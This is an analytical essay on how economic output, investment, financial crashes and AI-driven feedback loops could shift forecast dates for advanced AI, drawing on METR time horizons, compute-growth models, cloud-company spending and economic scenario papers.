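The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) projects computing power and research labour directly, without first estimating the size of the economy. It extrapolates METR's measure of task length to estimate when AI could replace a lab's whole coding staff, then adjusts for AI's help with research and for changes in the growth of inputs. Limits on investment, chip production, recruitment or electricity can therefore delay AI in the model, but economic output has no separate role. According to METR, Thomas Kwa has since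 described a simpler model based on this one, with eight parameters.

The AI Futures Project's model also leaves out the possibility that AI automates chip production and the rest of the economy. This was one of the main reasons Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used his judgement to adjust the model's result. He raised his estimate of the chance that AI would go from replacing coders to far surpassing humans within three years from the model's 43% to 60%.

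The forecasts are much more sensitive to other assumptions than to a few days' worth of inputs. The project's previous model put the automation of coding in 2027 or 2028, and the new one put it around 2032, mostly because it better accounted for how AI speeds up research. A model by Tom Davidson originally predicted AGI in 2040, but with newer data on compute and algorithms, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

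In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth rate of compute from now on would lengthen a four-year wait for an advance to eight years. By contrast, a 1% change in the level of inputs such as compute does not change their growth rate.

The AI Futures Project mentions a simple forecasting method that extends the growth of AI companies' revenue until it makes up most of world output. Under this method, a larger economy can push the forecast date back. If revenue grows 4.1-fold a year, a target that is 1% higher takes 2.6 days longer to reach. If revenue is also 1% higher, the date doesn't change. This is a good reason not to treat AI companies' share of GDP as a measure of AI's ability.

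### Could the economy lie behind the rest?

Output may be partly responsible for the larger influences. Better algorithms depend partly on having enough computing power to use them. The advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grows as models get bigger, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Researchers also needed compute to discover what worked. Even Kaplan, who emphasises algorithms, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

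AI's help with research also costs money. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Customers pay for a growing part of this. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. A much poorer world would have struggled to buy this much AI, however good the algorithms were.

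This is a strong argument that AI needs a large economy, but it doesn't make the next 1% much more important. The three or four days already include the extra discoveries that more compute makes possible and the feedback from better AI. To match the 10 months from AI's help at Anthropic, a 1% boost would have to raise research inputs by almost 90%. The evidence on research spending doesn't suggest a response anywhere near that large. Economic growth of a few per cent also can't explain much of a several-fold rise in revenue in a year, and most of the recent rise in AI spending came from a larger AI share of output.

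The comparison may also seem unfair because it sets a small change in output against very large changes in everything else. If algorithms improved 1% faster for a year, AI would arrive only about two days sooner, a smaller gain than from a lasting 1% boost to output. The timing of AI is therefore not unusually insensitive to the economy. But output rarely differs from its expected path by more than a few per cent outside a crisis, whereas the pace of research at one company seems to have doubled in a year.

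The figures below can't be added together, because AI helps research largely through better algorithms, and a delay at one company needn't delay the others.

| Influence | Time shift | What it moves | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1% higher, lastingly | 3–4 days earlier | Research | AI spending also rises by 1% |
| Customers have 1% more to spend | 1.4 days earlier | Access to existing abilities | Costs fall 13-fold a year |
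| One method that halves training compute | About 2.5 months earlier | Research | It works equally well in the largest models |
| One year of better algorithms | About 6.5 months earlier (2–11) | Research | Compute would have grown just as fast without them |
| One year of AI's help at Anthropic | About 10 months earlier (3–19) | Research | Progress is twice as fast, and 80% of the gain is due to AI |
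| One year of AI's help at Google DeepMind | No significant shift reported in October 2026 | Research | The company's index captures any speed-up |
| One year of experiments chosen as well as in *TasteVal* | Almost 2 months earlier | Research | The results carry over to a whole lab |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | 19 days later | Release | Customers had no equally good substitute |
| The same withdrawal, through lost income | About 1 day later | Research at Anthropic | A fifth of sales was lost, and research was cut to match |
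| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Less than 7 weeks later | Release | GPT-6.2 Astra was at least as able |
| All labs progress 10% more slowly for a year | 5 weeks later | Research | Every lab complies |
| Export controls that halve a lab's compute | Up to 6 months later | Research at that lab | Compute would have grown fourfold a year |

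## When could the economy change AI dates by years?

A financial crash that kept AI labs from expanding for two years would delay AI by about two years. A boom driven by AI could bring later advances forward by years, but only if the labs' expansion had come to depend on economic growth. Neither change can be estimated by scaling up the effect of a 1% boost.

If a recession leaves output permanently 4% below its earlier path and AI keeps its share of output, research inputs also end up 4% lower, and AI arrives 19 days late. If frightened investors also halve AI's share, inputs end up 52% lower, and AI arrives eleven months late. Investors can change their minds this much because they are betting on profits many years away.

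A crash can also cut off credit, so that companies cancel projects they still believe in. Slower growth does the most damage. A lab that loses some chips but then grows as fast as before stays a fixed number of days behind, while one that grows more slowly falls further behind every month. The table gives the eventual delay from some made-up shocks, if inputs would otherwise have grown 2.2-fold a year:

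| What happens to research inputs | Eventual delay |
|---|---|
| 1% lower for good | 5 days |
| 4% lower for good | 19 days |
| 52% lower for good | 11 months |
| Growth rate halves for three years, then recovers | 18 months |
| No growth for two years, then the old growth rate | 2 years |
| Inputs halve, then don't grow for two years | Almost 3 years |

### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues built their model to estimate what happens if labs can't keep expanding their computing power at the old pace. They start with METR's time horizon, *Y*, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a human expert) that an AI completes half the time. It depends on training compute, *C*, and algorithm quality, *A*:

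*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

*F* can be any smooth function. Algorithms improve as in the standard model of discovery, except that experimental compute is the only input.

They then add two observations about 2019 to 2025: the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates. In the model, this can happen only if 1% more effective compute always lengthens tasks by the same percentage, γ. If training and experimental compute grow together, then:

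growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. With their estimate of 0.45 for γ, and 0.95 for λ/β, the time horizon doubles about every seven months when compute grows fourfold a year. If compute only doubles each year, which is half the logarithmic growth rate, the time horizon takes about fourteen months to double.

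To test whether γ is constant, they compared larger and smaller models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They measured Llama's time horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from other benchmarks. This gave 30 data points. They let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level but fitted a single slope to all of them. That slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

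The slight levelling off among the largest models may occur because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, whereas the developers of the models in METR's data probably used more text for larger ones. Correcting for this difference raised the R² to 0.949. The test covers only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computing up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that spending then keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate. AI would manage month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 if the old trend in compute continued. It would reach an 80% success rate on such tasks seven years later than on the old trend.

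A slowdown delays more demanding milestones for longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months for one year and every fourteen months after that. A milestone five doublings away would take 58 months instead of 35, a delay of 23 months. One ten doublings away would take 128 months instead of 70, a delay of 58 months.

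Diminishing returns would lengthen the delay. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as models get bigger, the delay in reaching week-long tasks grew from two years to seven, and the fit improved slightly, to an R² of 0.972.

The model excludes by design a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve AI faster and faster without more chips. Labour never limits progress in the main version, so an unlimited supply of AI researchers would not speed it up.

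### How the forecasts look in late 2026

The time horizon has grown much faster than the rate assumed in the model. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated it with more and longer tasks. The doubling time for 2019 to 2025 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated time horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 12 hours.

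By May, the best models were too good for METR's test, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

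Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes would have grown to about 19 hours, roughly half a working week, after a year at the old pace. At the new pace, the time horizon would grow from a working week to a month by about the middle of 2027, six years before the model's date.

The predicted slowdown isn't due until about 2028, so this doesn't test it, but it does make the slowdown less important for month-long tasks, because AI is already close to doing them. If compute growth halved today and growth in the time horizon halved too, AI would need about 15 months instead of 7 to get from week-long tasks to month-long ones, a delay of 8 months rather than four years. For tasks that take a person a year, the delay would be about 20 months.

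The model's more serious problem is that it leaves out AI's help with research. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to this help. Infobae reports that METR also saw no evidence of an obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, although it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

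Some economists give more weight to inputs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason the faster pace might be temporary. Labs have been moving computing power into reinforcement learning from a low base, so this kind of training could grow faster than their total compute only until it took up a large share of the total. The essay predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, and the November figures show no sign of this yet.

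Naam objects mainly to the time horizon itself. He calculates that on real work inside the companies, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Predictions based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR's tasks have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, which makes them easier than most of what researchers do. AI may therefore manage month-long tasks in METR's tests well before it can do a month of a lab's ordinary work.

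### Would a fall in AI shares slow research?

*Finance and AI Timelines*, a response to the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that a bear market would delay AI progress. Investors tolerate losses while markets are rising but want profits when markets fall, so labs would move people and chips from research to products such as customer-service agents. According to the essay, work on a superhuman AI researcher would suffer most, because it earns nothing until it leads to much more powerful AI. Labs might eventually earn enough to pay for the data centres themselves, but that would take much longer.

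The essay predicted this pressure within 12 to 18 months. Since then, coding agents have become one of the labs' main products, and they are also the main way AI speeds up AI research. A lab that needed money quickly would probably keep working on them, but it might still give up long or risky experiments, which was the essay's broader point.

Commenters on the essay doubted that a bear market would change much. Google, which was profitable, had just caught up with the leading start-ups, so frontier research didn't depend on venture capital. Microsoft or Amazon could rescue OpenAI or Anthropic, and the American and Chinese governments might fund AI themselves if they feared losing to each other. One commenter also thought that OpenAI's investors had little desire to stop its chief executive, Sam Altman, from racing. These are good reasons to expect frontier research to survive a crash, but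 not to expect it to keep growing several-fold a year.

In a similar discussion with Benjamin Todd, who has written about a possible AI crash, a reader argued that AI is unusually sensitive to investment because its progress relies on exponential growth in chips and staff, which relies on exponential growth in spending. By contrast, a fall in Apple's share price in 2017 would hardly have affected the next iPhone, because Apple held more than $250 billion in cash that it couldn't find a good use for.

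Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot, but thought share prices could crash without causing one. His first argument was that the big cloud companies' revenues don't depend much on the business cycle. His second was that past investment has already determined much of the growth in computing power, so the effects of a cut might not appear for a couple of years, by which time new advances could have brought investors back. The reader changed his mind, though Todd himself had become less sure of the first argument, since companies now borrow more for data centres and spend more on them relative to revenue.

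Companies keep the chips they already have, which strengthens his point about past investment. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and would have bought another 150 over the next year, for a total of 250. If a crash halves purchases, the total still rises to 175, which is only 30% lower than it would have been and about five months behind. Even if nobody bought any chips for a year, computing power would be only one year behind. AI would slip by several years only if investment stayed low for several years.

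### The telecoms bust

Something like this happened to telecoms companies after 2000. They had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting the internet to grow even faster than it did. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq share index fell 78%. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, and American telecoms companies cut capital spending by roughly half.

US output grew by about 1% in 2001 and a little faster in 2002, which left it a few per cent below its late-1990s trend. With a pass-through of 1, that shortfall would have reduced telecoms investment by a few per cent. The actual fall was many times larger because investors had changed their minds about telecoms, and the collapse in investment was one of the causes of the 2001 recession.

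Internet traffic still roughly doubled every year, because most of the new fibre was unused and better equipment could send more data through each strand. Companies bought bankrupt networks cheaply. After an AI crash, a lab with cash could rent chips at low prices, and better algorithms would get more out of them.

AI would probably suffer more than the internet did, because chips wear out or become outdated within several years, while fibre lasts for decades. The telecoms companies had also built far more capacity than anyone needed, whereas in early 2026 demand for AI chips exceeded supply and was pushing up rents. Labs would have little idle capacity to grow into, apart from the chips that other users gave up.

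### Who pays for the data centres?

The four largest cloud companies spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion, but only because its suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity.

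The companies can no longer pay for all this out of their own income. Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* reports a Reuters analysis of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, which together invested $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $542.9 billion from their operations. This is the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, they took in $143.5 billion more than they invested. They have also cut share buybacks by 83%, so they can't save much more money that way.

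They cover the difference by borrowing and selling shares. CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* cites an estimate that companies had issued $419 billion of AI-related dollar bonds by mid-October, about 90% more than in all of 2025. Of the five, only Microsoft was still funding its spending from its own cash. Meta plans to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares, and Globes reports that the chip companies Nvidia and AMD will put in $4 billion between them. Both supply Meta, so if its plans went wrong, they would lose money on their investment as well as losing orders.

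Some of this financing should hold up well in a recession. Meta has sold bonds that mature in 2065 and Alphabet has sold a 100-year bond, according to *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026), so neither company has to refinance those debts during the next slump. Amazon has arranged an $80 billion credit line, part of more than $131 billion in new financing, according to *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (ServerNews, 2026). Such lines usually let a company borrow even when it can't sell bonds.

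Figures for 2027 allow a rough estimate of the delay if the big cloud companies lost all outside funding. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that they could invest as much as $1,163 billion that year, $163 billion more than their available cash. Without outside funding, they could still invest about $1,000 billion, or 14% less. If research inputs were also 14% lower, AI would arrive about ten weeks later. If a recession also cut the companies' income by a tenth, investment would be 23% lower and the delay would be about four months.

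Those delays would result from a credit crunch in which the companies still want to spend as much as they can. If confidence fell, they would choose to spend less, and nothing in their accounts sets a minimum. Shareholders are already uneasy. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% after its third-quarter results, which included another increase in planned spending. S&P has warned that it might lower Meta's credit rating because nobody knows when AI will earn more than it costs, though Meta disputes S&P's assessment.

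The totals also combine companies in very different financial positions. Microsoft recently offered $25 billion of bonds, and investors tried to buy about $115 billion. Oracle and the AI labs are less able to absorb a setback. If OpenAI or Anthropic couldn't pay for the computing power it had ordered, its cloud suppliers would lose income just when they needed it to service their debts. An ordinary recession would therefore probably delay AI progress by weeks or a few months if confidence in AI held, but a recession that began with a collapse of that confidence could delay it by a year or more.

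### When AI pays for more AI

The economy could also speed AI up by more than a 1% boost suggests. AI raises output, some of the additional output pays for more chips and research, and better AI then raises output again. Epoch AI's model of this loop, *GATE* (2025), has three parts:

- Investment in chips and research increases effective compute.
- More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and lets it supply more "digital workers" for each of them.
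- AI, people and other capital together produce output, which is either consumed or invested again.

Companies in the model expand gradually because building capacity faster costs more. An imaginary planner chooses the level of investment that gives people the most valuable consumption over time.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30%, which economists call explosive, requires AI to do 50% to 70% of tasks. They found that the remaining human tasks hold growth back less than they had expected. This drag on growth is called the Baumol effect. For instance, if AI makes software almost free but builders work no faster, building comes to dominate costs, and the economy can't grow much faster than construction does.

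They also added three more cautious assumptions to the model: investors couldn't capture all the benefits of their research, investors were unsure how much AI could automate, and workers who lost their tasks couldn't move to other ones. With all three, the model's economy still grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's exact numbers. By default it predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. It also has the planner investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. They suggest several reasons why nobody invested that much, such as fear of future regulation, but say they don't know which is right. If the world puts 1% of its output into AI when a planner would put in 24%, something other than the size of the economy is limiting AI investment. A change in investors' beliefs could multiply that investment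 many times without any growth in output.

In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub admired the model's treatment of technology but objected to its assumption that people and AI complement each other to a fixed degree. In reality, an AI that begins by doing routine work for experts might later replace or supervise them. He also wanted to see how taxes, subsidies and competition would change the planner's choices. In practice, companies may invest too little because they ignore some of the benefits of their research to others, or too much because they ignore some of the dangers and race to dominate the market.

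In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls some of the model's assumptions "fatal" because they amount to ignoring superhuman AI. As far as he could tell, the model didn't capture how much faster and better AI researchers might become, or whether they could speed up the building of chip factories. It also didn't set aside computing power for experiments. Even its most aggressive settings gave slower progress than he thought likely. His criticism suggests that the feedback loop through the wider economy may matter less than the one inside the labs, where better AI improves AI without economic output having to rise first.

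### From modest to extreme growth

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, compares three possible paths for the US economy up to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the modest scenario, AI does 4% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and raises productivity on them by about 35%. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of tasks and more than doubles productivity on them, and unemployment reaches 11.9%, compared with 3.9% in the modest scenario.

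The table also includes two calculations of how the extra output would affect AI. Both assume that AI spending stays a constant share of output and that research inputs grow 2.2-fold a year.

| Scenario | Output in 2030, compared with no AI | Growth in 2030 | How much sooner AI eventually arrives | What a 1% boost to output grows into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | 2.4% | 7 days | 1.005% |
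| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 5.4% | 5 weeks | 1.05% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | 15.4% | 4 months | 1.2% |

Even an economy a third larger would bring AI forward by only about four months, but AI labs might get more than their usual share of output. In the extreme scenario, almost all the gains go to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher than it would have been without AI, while workers' total income barely changes. If AI spending rose in line with capital income, AI would arrive about nine months sooner.

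Korinek and colleagues include a feedback loop through research, but it is weak. Research gets a fixed share of output, so its budget grows in proportion to the economy. But a 1% increase in research raises the stock of ideas by only about 0.35%, and that takes decades. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is on course to rise by 10%, but by 2030 it has risen by only 0.6%.

AI algorithms respond more strongly and quickly to research inputs than ideas in general do. With values of λ/β between 0.95 and 2.4, the same increase in research inputs would eventually make algorithms 30% to 95% better. Korinek and colleagues also leave out the way research could lead to further automation, and they assume a path for AI progress in each scenario, so they regard their research effect as a lower bound. Their model has no business cycles or financial crises, so it can't show a boom that ends in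 a crash.

### When a small boost grows

The last column of the table follows from how much output returns from each trip around the loop. A 1% boost brings AI forward by a few days, and the economy then gets a few days' worth of AI-driven growth early. In the substantial scenario, AI adds 3.4 percentage points to yearly growth, so having it 4.6 days sooner raises output by about 0.04%. Ignoring delays, the fraction that comes back is:

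loop gain = pass-through × (growth that AI adds to output / growth rate of research inputs)

Both growth rates here are continuous. The extra output feeds back through the loop, so the total boost is 1% divided by (1 − loop gain). With a gain of 0.04, a 1% boost becomes about 1.04% or 1.05%. With a gain of 0.5, it would become 2%. If the gain is 1 or more, each round adds at least as much as the one before, so the boost keeps growing.

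The gain is far below 1 today because research inputs grow much faster than the economy. Labs are taking a larger share of output and of the world's chips, and they would do so even without another 1% of output. The gain rises when that expansion slows and AI starts to add a lot to growth.

Suppose spending on AI has reached a ceiling as a share of output, so it grows only as fast as the economy, while chips become 30% more cost-effective each year. A tenfold increase in computing power then takes eight years at the modest scenario's growth rate of 2.4%, and five and a half years at the extreme scenario's 15.4%. In this case, the economy's growth rate changes AI dates by two and a half years.

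A one-off boost of 1% still does much less. In the fast-growing case, the gain is about 0.32, so the 1% boost grows to 1.5% and brings AI forward by about 13 days. With a pass-through of 1, the gain would reach 1 only if AI added as many percentage points to output growth as the growth rate of research inputs, which would take something like the explosive growth in GATE. The percentage gap between the boosted and unboosted economies could then become very large, but the boosted economy might still be only days or weeks ahead.

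The loop also works only if the labs are short of money. If they are waiting for chip factories or power plants, richer investors mostly bid up prices. Slow adoption weakens the loop further, because a model raises output only when people use it. Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 AI did about 10% of the work it was suited to, and that by 2030 it will do between 20% and 60%. A boost to output today would come back as money for research only after new chips were built, better models were trained and people gradually adopted them.
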